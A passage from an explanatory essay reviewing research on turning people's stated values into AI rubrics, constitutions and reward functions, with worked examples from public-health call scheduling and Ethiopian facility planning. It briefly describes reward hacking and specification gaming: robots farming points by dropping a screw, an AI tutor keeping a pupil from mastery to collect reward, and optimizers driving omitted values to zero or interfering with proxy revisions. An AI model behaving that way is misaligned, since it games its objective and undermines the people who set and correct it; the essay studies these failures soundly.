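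Other examples that Hitzig and colleagues print in both versions show similar changes. In one, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The wording "avoid endorsing or repeating" sexist stereotypes became "challenge" them, so an answer that ignores the stereotypes satisfies the first version but not the second. One participant had wanted a clear moral objection, and another a neutral tone without scolding. The short list includes neither request, so a reader can't tell that people disagreed.

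The short list instead favors one side of a disagreement about how the model should discuss the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One person had asked the model to add no moral or religious commentary "unless asked", while others wanted it to discuss how the practice affects women. The short list requires the model to mention gender equality and omits the "unless asked" condition.

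The selection doesn't always remove conflicts, either. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list requires the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The second criterion is hard to reconcile with the first. GPT-5-Chat got credit for both in the published scores, although its answer left a blank for the parents to fill in with their own belief.

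### Do the short rubrics work as well as the full ones?

In the main test, the short rubrics predicted people's preferences no worse than the full ones, though they should have done worse if they had lost so much. Hitzig and colleagues gave 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, up to 20 prompts each from a set of 140, and had them rank three answers to every prompt. The researchers then averaged the rankings for each prompt and counted how often the rubrics put a pair of answers in the same order as the average ranking. The full version scored 0.75 and the short one 0.76, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

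This is evidence for the short version. Most of what participants wrote about basic income amounted to "give evidence and show both sides", and a list that keeps those two points is usually enough to pick the answer most people like. Four criteria seem to work about as well as fifteen for choosing between ordinary answers on behalf of a crowd.

The test provides much less information about conditions and conflicts, for two reasons. The first is that it averages people's rankings. Suppose ten parents rank three plans for AI tutors. Seven rank them A, B, C, while the father and two others rank them C, B, A. The average positions are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, so the crowd's ranking is A, B, C. A rubric that ignores the father's group can match this ranking perfectly, although it gets only 70% of the parents' individual comparisons right. CoVal shows a similar gap. Both versions matched individuals'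 comparisons only a little over 60% of the time, though some of that gap is noise that averaging removes.

The other reason is that all three answers to a prompt were versions of the same answer. One was the answer the crowd had liked best in the original study, one was a rewrite of it that added points from the full rubric, and one was a rewrite of it for general helpfulness. Such versions will often be alike on the point that a lost condition was about. To find out whether dropping "unless there is overwhelming evidence" matters, people would have to compare a neutral answer with one that takes a side, on a question where the evidence is overwhelming.

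The two versions also ordered about 90% of the pairs the same way. With three pairs for each of 140 prompts, they could differ on roughly 42 pairs. The short version's lead of 0.01 would mean that it was right on about 23 of these and the full version on about 19, roughly what a coin toss would give.

In the original study, the four answers to each prompt represented different viewpoints, so they are a better test of whether disagreement is lost. The full version scored 0.61 on these answers and the short one 0.58. Counting only the improvement over guessing, the short version kept 0.08 of 0.11, or about 73%. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because participants wrote their criteria after seeing those same answers, which may favor the longer list. Hitzig and colleagues also warn against comparing the two studies directly. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if shortening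 loses more where people disagree.

The 0.61 may be more surprising, since even with everything participants wrote, the rubrics were only modestly better than guessing at predicting how those participants had just ranked the answers. Either people's criteria leave out much of what drives their rankings, or adding up points is a poor way to combine those criteria. The interviews about kidney patients suggest that both are possible, since people used thresholds and tie-breakers and changed their minds as they talked. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic tool and caution that using them as a training target could encourage checklist-style answers.

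### Keeping people's reasons

Some researchers have tried to recover the reasons behind people's choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with pairs of answers and a record of which one a person preferred. A language model suggests principles that would explain each choice. Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group at random. The model then applies every remaining principle to all the pairs, and the ones that predict the choices best become the constitution. (The lists that Clifford and colleagues tested came from this method and their improved version of it.)

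The principles do carry information. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a dataset, so that the answers a model would usually favor were wrong. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 61% with one it had inferred from other reversed choices.

But Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy" compression and note that quite different lists can explain the same choices. By default, the method also discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It would drop a principle about signs of suicidal intent unless such signs came up in at least one conversation in ten.

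A person's choice between two answers can also suggest the wrong reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the AI apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it asks what the two words mean. A person preferred the second, and a model might learn from this that people like detail. But the person chose it because they found the first answer "a little snarky" and thought the request for English was dismissive.

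*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by generating more guesses. A model plays several characters who debate why someone might have preferred an answer, and the method derives principles from the debate. In the paper's tests on creative tasks, this predicted people's preferences better on average than earlier methods based on principles, and language models that compared the constitutions preferred the new ones. A debate may well raise the possibility that the first answer was snarky. But the model invents the characters, so the person who made the choice still has no say in which explanation is adopted.

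Bell and colleagues use the reasons people gave. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, combines a dataset in which people explained their choices between answers with a survey in which people described the values they wanted AI to follow in general. A model rewrites each text as one or more principles, software groups similar principles, and the model summarizes each group. The final constitution has five principles from each source.

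The researchers showed this constitution to 51 people, next to one from the older method that used the same choices without the reasons:

| Question | Grounded | Inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer for yourself? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |

The preference is clear, but it may have little to do with keeping people's reasons. The older constitution is almost entirely about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The new one also covers false information, harm and bias, and many participants mentioned such subjects when they explained their preference. These subjects probably came from the survey of general values, which was not available to the older method. A fairer test would compare the five principles that came from people's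 reasons with five that a model inferred from the same choices alone.

When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they had no clear preference for either set and rated the older ones slightly higher on fairness (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That seems right, since a person can like each of ten principles about style and still notice that none of them mentions honesty. The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The first model made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, and the second did so in 37%.

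None of this measures faithfulness to the people who gave the reasons, because they weren't the ones who compared the constitutions. The method also removes much of what they wrote. The instructions for the first step tell the model not to mention the specific things people discussed, and those for the summaries tell it not to highlight "contextual details". The father's "only if a teacher reads what they tell her" is such a detail. One person in the survey wrote "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses", and the model turned this into a rule about what AI should provide to anybody. None of the ten final principles contains an "if" or an "unless".

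Bell and colleagues describe the result as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, and note that those people have never seen it. A developer could start with the people who explained their choices, showing each of them the five principles that came from the explanations and the answers a model picks when it applies them. Each person could then point out the picks they disagree with.

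## What is lost when a stated priority becomes a reward function?

A model that applies a constitution can reread its sentences for every answer. A reward function replaces those sentences with a formula. The software that uses it receives only numbers, so anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the result.

Several research papers study the same phone service in India, run by the non-profit ARMMAN, which sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and a live call from a health worker can bring them back, but there are far more mothers than the health workers can call. ARMMAN uses software to pick whom to call each week. It treats the problem as a "restless bandit", a mathematical model for sharing out limited help among people whose situations change whether or not anyone helps them. The software estimates how much reward a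 call to each mother would add and picks those with the highest estimates. In the standard version, every mother who listens counts equally.

### From a sentence to a line of code

What if a health worker wants to favor some mothers? Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, let a language model turn the request into a reward function. They tested this only in simulation, with Google's Gemini Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken. It works like this:

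1. The model receives a request, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution", and a list of facts about each mother, including her age group, her income bracket and who owns the phone.
2. It writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. For each candidate, a program learns by trial and error whom to call, in a simulation that uses records of 7,668 mothers.
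4. The program reports how much of the total listening each group accounts for, by age, income, education and so on.
5. The model compares these reports with the request and picks a candidate, which then serves as an example for a second round.

Steps 3 to 5 are there because a reward function is hard to judge by reading it. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), who work on the same phone service, point out in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that the formula should be judged by who gets called once the software has optimized it. They trained a model to write the formulas directly, and it did about as well as the 2024 loop at a much lower running cost.

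Behari and colleagues wrote their own formula for each of 16 requests and treated it as the right answer. On their scale, random calls score 0 and calls chosen with the human formula score 1. Treating all mothers alike scored 0.57 on average, a formula that Gemini Pro wrote in a single attempt scored 0.87, and the full loop scored 0.93.

That is a good result if the human formulas are right, but look at the one for the oldest mothers:

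$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s\cdot\text{oldest}$$

Here *s* is 1 if a mother is listening and 0 if she isn't, and *oldest* is 1 if she is in the oldest age group. A listening mother in that group is worth 2.1, and any other listening mother is worth 0.1. Although the request was to favor the oldest group "slightly", the software will favor it unless a call to somebody else would do more than 21 times as much good.

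One of Gemini Pro's formulas for this request, *s* + 0.2*s* · *oldest*, makes the ratio 1.2 to 1, which seems much closer to what the sentence means. But in this test, departing from the human formula could only lower the model's score. Behari and colleagues' published sample prompt also includes a worked example with the same weights of 0.1 and 2, so some of the agreement may come from copying.

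### The "technically challenged" mothers

The researchers also checked whether the model's formulas used the right facts about the mothers. The middle column below gives the share of facts in the model's formulas that were also in the human formula. All figures are for the full loop.

| Who should get priority | Share of facts that match | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who speak Hindi | 0.87 | 0.98 |
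| The oldest mothers | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Mothers with little education | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| The poorest 12.5% | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Women who don't own their phone | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| "Technically challenged" mothers | 0.06 | 0.92 |

For the clear requests, the model's formulas included most of the facts needed. They had all the facts in the human formula for Hindi speakers and 84% of those in the formula for the oldest mothers. The shares in the table are low partly because the model also added other facts, such as a second age group.

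A model's formula can match the human one poorly without being wrong. To prioritize women without their own phone, the human formula rewards those whose phone belongs to their husband or family. A model could express the same condition as "the woman is not the owner" and get no credit for a match, which may explain how a share of 0.11 can occur alongside an outcome of 0.97.

The last row is different because the request itself is vague. It asks the model to infer "technical challenges in reaching the phone" and give those mothers slight preference. The researchers had in mind women who don't own their phone. In one run that they print in full, Gemini Pro picked this formula:

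$$R = s\,(1 + 5\cdot\text{age 10–20} + 4\cdot\text{age 21–30} + 3\cdot\text{speaks Gujarati} + 2\cdot\text{family owns phone})$$

Leaving language aside, a 19-year-old with her own phone counts for 6, and a 35-year-old who depends on her husband's phone counts for 1. That is roughly the reverse of what the researchers meant. But the simulation gave the model little reason to reject the formula, since women without their own phone accounted for 66.2% of the listening under it and 65.3% under the alternative.

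Formulas that use the wrong facts can still score 0.92, and Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may find substitutes that correlate with the right facts. The scale also makes scores look high, since treating everybody alike already scores 0.64 on this request. The loop closed about 78% of the remaining distance to the human formula, which is still respectable. However, a substitute works only as long as it correlates with the fact it replaces, and ARMMAN wants to adjust its priorities when the service moves to new regions, where that correlation may not hold.

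### Does "and" mean both or either?

Even a request with no vague words can become two very different formulas. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give the example "Prioritize agents with A=0 and prioritize agents with B=1". Let A=0 mean that a mother has a low income and B=1 that she is older. A model could write either *s*(1−A)B or *s*(1−A) + *s*B. For mothers who are listening, so that *s* is 1, the rewards are:

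| Mother | *s*(1−A)B | *s*(1−A) + *s*B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and older (A=0, B=1) | 1 | 2 |
| Low income only (A=0, B=0) | 0 | 1 |
| Older only (A=1, B=1) | 0 | 1 |
| Neither (A=1, B=0) | 0 | 0 |

Under the product, a young mother with a low income earns no reward, although the request names her group. The sum includes her, so it is the better reading here, but it also makes a mother with both traits worth exactly twice as much as a mother with one, which nobody asked for. Both formulas give no reward for a mother with neither trait. Prioritizing some people usually means that others come later, not that they don't count. Adding *s* to the sum would fix that, with a reward of 3 for a mother with both traits, 2 for a mother with either one, and 1 for a mother with neither.

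The father who wants AI tutors "only if a teacher reads what they tell her" has the opposite problem. Adding learning and teacher reading put his last choice first. Multiplying them gives 0.6 for supervised tutors and 0 for the other two options, so his first choice scores highest, though unsupervised tutors now tie with no tutors. In English, "and" can express either a condition, which suits a product, or a list, which suits a sum, so someone who writes "prioritize older and poorer mothers" could mean either.

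### Who loses the calls?

The number of calls is fixed, so calling one mother means not calling another. When Verma and colleagues gave the 2024 loop the request "Prioritize agents with low income", engagement rose among low-income mothers and fell among highly educated ones, though the request didn't mention education. Income and education tend to go together, so a formula based on one also changes how calls are distributed across the other.

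If the request names two groups, they compete as well. To handle this, the researchers built what they call a Social Choice Language Model, which separates writing formulas from choosing one. Gemini Pro writes 20 candidates. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request, and then combines the scores by a rule that the user picks. Economists call such a rule a *social welfare function*. It can add the scores, multiply them, or look only at the lowest. Here are three invented candidates:

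| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| G | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

F has the highest sum but does almost nothing for older mothers. H has the highest minimum, and the two groups do equally well under it. G has the highest product and lies in between. The right choice can't be determined from the health worker's sentence. When a model chooses by itself, she doesn't learn that there was a choice, and the option she gets may not be a good one. Verma and colleagues found that the earlier loop sometimes heavily favored one group and sometimes picked a formula when another was better for both groups.

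They tested the rules on 12 requests that each named two groups. Their simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. It used real records of how mothers' listening changed without calls, but synthetic effects for the calls, because there had been too few real calls to estimate them. The table shows how engagement changed compared with treating everyone alike.

| How the system chose the formula | Both groups' changes, added | Group that did worse |
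|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, first attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| The 2024 loop | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Sum of the scores | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Product of the scores | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Minimum of the scores | +11.5% | +2.1% |

The loop's −5.3% means that, on average, one of the two groups the request told the system to prioritize ended up less engaged than it would have been without any request. The explicit rules avoided this. Oddly, the minimum rule gave up nearly half of the combined gain without doing any more for the group that did worse, so on these figures a health worker would have little reason to pick it.

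All of these results depend on how "low" and "high" are defined. Verma and colleagues counted only the most extreme level of each trait, such as the lowest of seven income brackets. When they counted the two most extreme levels, the minimum rule did better than the sum for the group that did worse (+0.3% against −1.2%). When they counted three, every method in the table left the prioritized groups worse off than no priority. This isn't very surprising, because three levels can cover much of the population and prioritizing anybody lowered total engagement by several percent. But a health worker who says "low income" might well mean the bottom three brackets.

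The separate scores also helped with side effects. The researchers added a request to leave engagement patterns alone for any trait the health worker hadn't mentioned, and measured shifts with the earth-moving distance described earlier:

| System and request | Gain for prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 loop, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| 2024 loop, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
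| Explicit scores, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Explicit scores, side effects scored too | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the model in words to avoid side effects eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shift, whereas scoring the side effects explicitly cut the shift by more than two thirds. This comparison makes explicit scoring look somewhat better than it is, because the system chose its formulas by much the same measure that the researchers used to grade them.

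Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from inaccurate scores. If every score is between α and 1/α times the true one, the chosen candidate falls short of the best one by at most 1 − α² on the user's rule, or 19% when α = 0.9. This limit guarantees little if the program measures the wrong thing, because α could then be close to 0. In the version that did best, the scores came from formulas that Gemini Pro had written for each part of the request, such as "low income" or "older".

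### A guarantee for coverage but not for advice

A planner for health posts in Ethiopia does not turn experts' advice into a reward function, at least while it makes its plan. The country's Ministry of Health is upgrading some rural posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it can't afford to upgrade them all. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute to combine two aims, which are to increase coverage (the number of people within a two-hour walk of an upgraded post) and to follow advice that experts give in ordinary language.

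The planner first picks sites one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most people. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the advice and moves one or two posts between districts. The software picks the best sites for the new district totals, the model comments on what changed, and the cycle repeats.

Two settings between 0 and 1 limit how much coverage the advice can cost. The first, α, is the share of posts that a minimum standard applies to. The second, β, sets the standard, as a fraction of what the best remaining site anywhere would add. With 20 posts, α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, five posts must each add at least half as many people as the best site would. The resulting guarantee is

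$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;\left(1-e^{-\alpha\beta}\right)\times\text{best possible coverage}$$

To see why, compare the plan so far with the best possible set of 20 posts. Those 20 sites together would close the gap in coverage, so at least one of them would close a twentieth of it or more. A post that meets the standard closes at least β/20 of the gap. After 20α such posts, the share of the gap that remains is at most

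$$\left(1-\tfrac{\beta}{20}\right)^{20\alpha}\le e^{-\alpha\beta}$$

With α and β both at 1, the plan is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The guarantee falls to 12% with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, and disappears with α = 0. These are worst cases, and actual plans should usually do much better.

The advice has no such guarantee, and it is much harder to tell whether the planner followed it. No real experts took part in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 20 sentences of advice on behalf of four imaginary experts, with deliberate contradictions, and then wrote the code that scored each plan's agreement with them from 0 to 1. The planner used a model from the same family. Suppose an expert says to favor "remote" districts, meaning those without roads, but both models take the word to mean far from the regional capital. The plan would then get a high score for favoring distant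 districts, even if it neglected the ones without roads.

The scoring code also uses only the number of posts each district gets, so advice about where to build within a district, such as on the near side of a river that floods, can't affect the score. The final number can't show which expert lost when two disagreed.

Within these limits, the results are plausible. In all three regions tested, plans agreed better with the advice when feedback came as comments in words rather than as numbers, though coverage was slightly lower. Trabelsi and colleagues note that both versions met the coverage guarantee, but they ran this comparison with α = 0, where the guarantee requires nothing. In a separate test, raising α generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice, as expected.

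### Comparing outcomes instead of describing them

Perhaps people shouldn't have to describe a trade-off at all. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes a method called EARS, which uses choices between two outcomes instead. Two copies of a language model, one playing the person and the other a facilitator, first discuss what might matter and agree on a few measurable quantities. For pandemic lockdown rules, these could be the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the rules. The software then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two quantities, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. It asks which outcome in each pair is better and calculates the weight of each quantity from the answers.

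The researchers tested this with Gemini 3 on simulated lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic, using two target formulas for each. In the version below, one model saw the target formula and described it in great detail. Another model either wrote a reward function directly from this description or used it to answer the comparisons for EARS. The score measures how closely the resulting function's ranking of 500 simulated outcomes matched the target's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

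| What the target formula rewards | Formula written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdowns: strict and steady rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed balanced against safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the sixth target, which balances infections against strictness, EARS beat the direct formula but scored only 0.32. With only three runs of each method, the smaller differences may be noise. The insulin result still stands out, because the description was probably more exact than anything a person could write, and Gemini 3 turned it into a formula that ranked outcomes little better than chance.

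The traffic rows suggest that the difficulty lies in trade-offs. The model reproduced the target perfectly when only speed mattered, but neither method came close when speed had to be weighed against safety. With a shorter description, of the kind a careful person might write, EARS did even worse on that trade-off than the direct formula.

No people took part in this test either. A formula or a language model supplied every preference, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't know whether people can judge made-up outcomes that may be physically impossible. Real people might also give inconsistent answers. EARS looks for the comparisons that would narrow down the weights most, and many of these may be close calls for a real person. The people who judged kidney patients often changed their answers on close calls.

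### Should objectives stay in ordinary language?

If a long, exact description can become a bad formula, one option is to do without the formula, as Su and colleagues (discussed in the first section) propose. They imagine furniture-assembly robots that learn to collect points by picking up and dropping the same screw. No one who read "assemble the furniture" would count that as success. Su and colleagues also argue that written instructions carry over to new settings more easily than the weights in a formula. An instruction to avoid collisions while getting a lot done makes sense for two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital, but an engineer would probably have to adjust the weights each time.

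The phone service offers some support for this. The word "slightly" was clear enough until someone converted it to a ratio of 21 to 1, and a sensible health worker would probably have found the right mothers from the phrase "technical challenges in reaching the phone."

Su and colleagues' strongest evidence, however, is about writing better formulas rather than doing without them. They cite a system called EUREKA, in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions that beat human experts' on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. As Behari and colleagues point out, that system could check its attempts against a numerical measure of success. A request to favor poorer mothers "slightly" comes with no such measure, unlike a task such as turning an object in a robot's hand. Su and colleagues propose experiments to test their claims but haven't run them.

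Speed is a practical obstacle too. By one estimate, a call to GPT-4 takes 1 to 10 seconds, compared with microseconds for a simple formula. Behari and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated steps to evaluate each request. If a model had to reread the request at every step, evaluating one request would take between one and twelve days. Newer or smaller models may be much faster, but software that learns by trial and error would still need many of these judgments.

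As with the tutoring plans, the more basic problem is that leaving a priority in words doesn't remove the choice of how much weight to give it. If a model reads the sentence and decides how many of the 210 calls go to older mothers, nobody sees the ratio it used. When Verma and colleagues left that decision to Gemini Pro, one of the two favored groups tended to lose out. A 2026 model might well do better. But Trabelsi and colleagues, who left the advice in words while making the plan, needed a formula to check whether the plan followed it.

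A better approach is to keep the sentence and the formula together and let the person who wrote the sentence check what the formula does. Behari and colleagues already expect health experts to look at the simulated results for each group before anyone uses a formula. The software could show the health worker how many calls would go to mothers who are poor and older, only poor, only older, or neither, and which groups would get fewer calls than last week. If the row for young, poor mothers shows zero, she can tell without looking at the code that the model misread her "and".

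## When does a small omission do large damage?

The health worker can catch a misread "and" because she sees who would lose calls before anyone relies on the formula. Other formulas run for years without such a check. Leaving something out of them can do anything from almost no damage to ruining the result. How much damage it does depends a lot on how hard the system optimizes and whether more of one good can make up for less of another.

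### Thirty hours of teachers' time

Suppose a school divides 30 hours of teachers' time a week among preparing lessons (*a*), helping pupils in person (*b*) and reading reports from an AI tutor (*c*). Software draws up the timetable, but its objective leaves out the reading. If the real value of a timetable is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best split is then ten hours each, but the software picks 15, 15 and 0, which loses about 18% of the possible value. If the value is instead the cube root of *a* × *b* × *c*, the best split is still ten hours each, but the software's timetable is worth nothing because *c* is zero.

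| Hours of reading (the rest split equally) | √*a* + √*b* + √*c* | Loss | Cube root of *abc* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.49 | none | 10 | none |
| 7 | 9.43 | 0.6% | 9.75 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 8.62 | 9% | 5.95 | 41% |
| 0 | 7.75 | 18% | 0 | 100% |

With the first formula, better lessons and more personal help partly make up for the missing reading hours, but with the second, nothing can make up for them. If the value were *a* + *b* + *c*, dropping the reading would not reduce it. With either formula, taking three hours away from the reading does little harm, and losing the last hour accounts for about half the loss or more.

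The father's "only if" is stricter than either formula, because he ranks unread tutors below none.

Optimizing an incomplete objective can also improve on the starting point. If the school had started with 28 hours of reading and one hour for each of the other tasks, the first formula would give 7.29. The software would raise that to 9.49 before bringing it down to 7.75, still above 7.29.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

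The damage in this example has a limit because nobody can read for fewer than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it has none. They assume that:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
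- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and rises with every attribute it includes.
- The system continues until the proxy is as high as it can get.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the system could take a little more from it and use that to increase something the proxy includes. They note that this isn't necessarily bad, since the lowest level may be tolerable.

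Their main theorem is about how bad things can get. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of a state *s* to the person, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that there are enough resources for it. The theorem requires that for every level of value *u*, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, any large enough change makes the world either impossible or bad. If so, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level you care to name, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, the guarantee fails.

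The proof uses compactness, which ensures that among the possible states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, shifting a little more from an omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts produces a state with a higher proxy score than any state worth *u* or more. A system that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up in a state worth less than *u*.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommendation system want ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and drops. The example limits resources by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. The four attributes can then total at most 20, but fully optimizing the proxy leaves a total of about 14, with variety and well-being at zero. The loss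 stops there because pushing them below zero would use up resources too.

### Mentioning everything isn't enough

The theorem covers only proxies that leave something out entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that a proxy can also be simpler than a person's values while still responding to everything the person cares about. It therefore studies proxies that include every attribute but get the trade-offs wrong.

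An objective that slightly underweights a value can fail as badly as one that omits it. Suppose the timetable software maximizes *a* + *b* + 0.9*c*, where *c* is hours of reading and *a* and *b* are hours of other activities, including lessons. Although an hour of reading counts for 90% as much as any other hour, the highest-scoring timetable still has no reading, because moving an hour from reading to lessons always adds 0.1 to the score.

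Cross and colleagues prove that a bad proxy of this kind exists whenever people would hate at least one of the states in which nobody can have more of one good without less of another. The proof assumes a limit on how much of each good anyone can have. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager, whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

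They show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They admit that some of their constructions are quite artificial. In one, an AI rates three of the four possible settings of a railway junction exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, which causes a crash.

Extreme errors of this sort matter more as a system searches through more options. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how common huge errors in the measure are compared with huge true values. As the errors become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then does harm. A district that compares three tutoring plans probably won't come across one that its score badly overrates, but software that generates ten thousand plans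 may well find one and will pick it.

A small addition to an objective can do the same damage as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that receive a small reward for a step toward a goal and never move past that step. For example, an AI tutor might receive a small reward for each day a pupil practices fractions and a large one when she masters them, followed by a long stretch of other work with no reward. If the tutor's average reward is higher when she never masters them, it will keep her practicing.

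### Correcting the proxy along the way

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to make the system leave omitted attributes as they are. If reading time stays the same, the software can only move time between lessons and personal help, so any gain it makes is real. But it is hard to hold many attributes steady when nobody has written them down.

Another option is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before the first revision, so the best policy is to switch it off immediately. But if the system wastes nothing, the person can include in the proxy whatever they currently most want a little more of, allow a small change, and then choose again. Each round is an improvement as long as the system works slowly enough and doesn't interfere with the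 revisions.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. For example, suppose the first value formula applies and the timetable gives the three tasks 16, 10 and 4 hours. An extra hour is worth least for the first task and most for the third, so the person puts those two in the proxy and holds the second constant. The software then moves six hours from the first task to the third, leaving 10 hours for each task.

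All of this requires someone who can see what is running short. If the school board's weekly report doesn't list hours of reading, nobody will know to add them to the next proxy. Cross and colleagues prefer to weaken the optimizer itself, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the best one.

### Treating the objective as a clue

A system could also allow for mistakes in the objective from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the formula an engineer writes as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Because she didn't think of lava, a robot that takes her formula literally may drive through it.

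Their method assumes that she wrote a formula that works well in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\text{stated formula}\mid\text{true goal})\propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here *V* is how well the robot would meet her true goal in those places if it followed her stated formula, and β is how skilled she is at writing formulas. The robot uses this to infer the goals she might have. Those places had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava fits her formula as well as one that ignores it. The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible goals, so it drives around the lava.

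Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Grice's account of how hearers work out what a speaker implies, because the robot uses the situation in which Alice wrote the formula to interpret it.

The method suits the father's case. Suppose the district wrote its scoring formula while comparing plans in which a teacher read everything, and scored them only on learning. Any weight on the teacher's reading would have led to the same choice, so the formula doesn't show how much that reading matters. If someone later proposed a cheaper plan with no reader, a system using the method would avoid the plan or ask about it.

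In simulated grid worlds, the method made robots much better at avoiding lava, though it worked less well when they first had to classify the terrain from raw measurements. It also makes robots avoid anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and it can't work if the true goal isn't among those the robot considers. The experiments involved no people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

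### Valuing things that nobody can measure directly

Asking questions works only if the person and the system are talking about the same things. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that people value things in their own picture of the world, such as other people's happiness. They infer most of these things and never observe them. The problem is to find what in the real world, if anything, these ideas refer to.

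Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If a few pictures do show mass graves in the news, the AI may learn only that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. More rankings won't help, because the person can judge only what the pictures show, even though they care about what is really happening.

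On a smaller scale, the father could inspect the school's records of opened messages, approve of them, and still not have what he wanted.

Some ideas may not refer to anything. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A parent who wants a tutor that "really cares" about her child may be in the same position. If so, no formula can capture what she asked for. Wentworth doesn't offer a solution, but notes that some ideas are much easier to match to something in the world. Even an alien could recognize that "tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth.

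### When people adopt the measure

People can also change to fit the measure. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who wouldn't go to the opera on holiday because it didn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. In Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to that person.

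According to Nguyen, the law school rankings discussed in the first section led many students, unlike the deans, to care about the ranking itself and stop asking what they wanted from a legal education.

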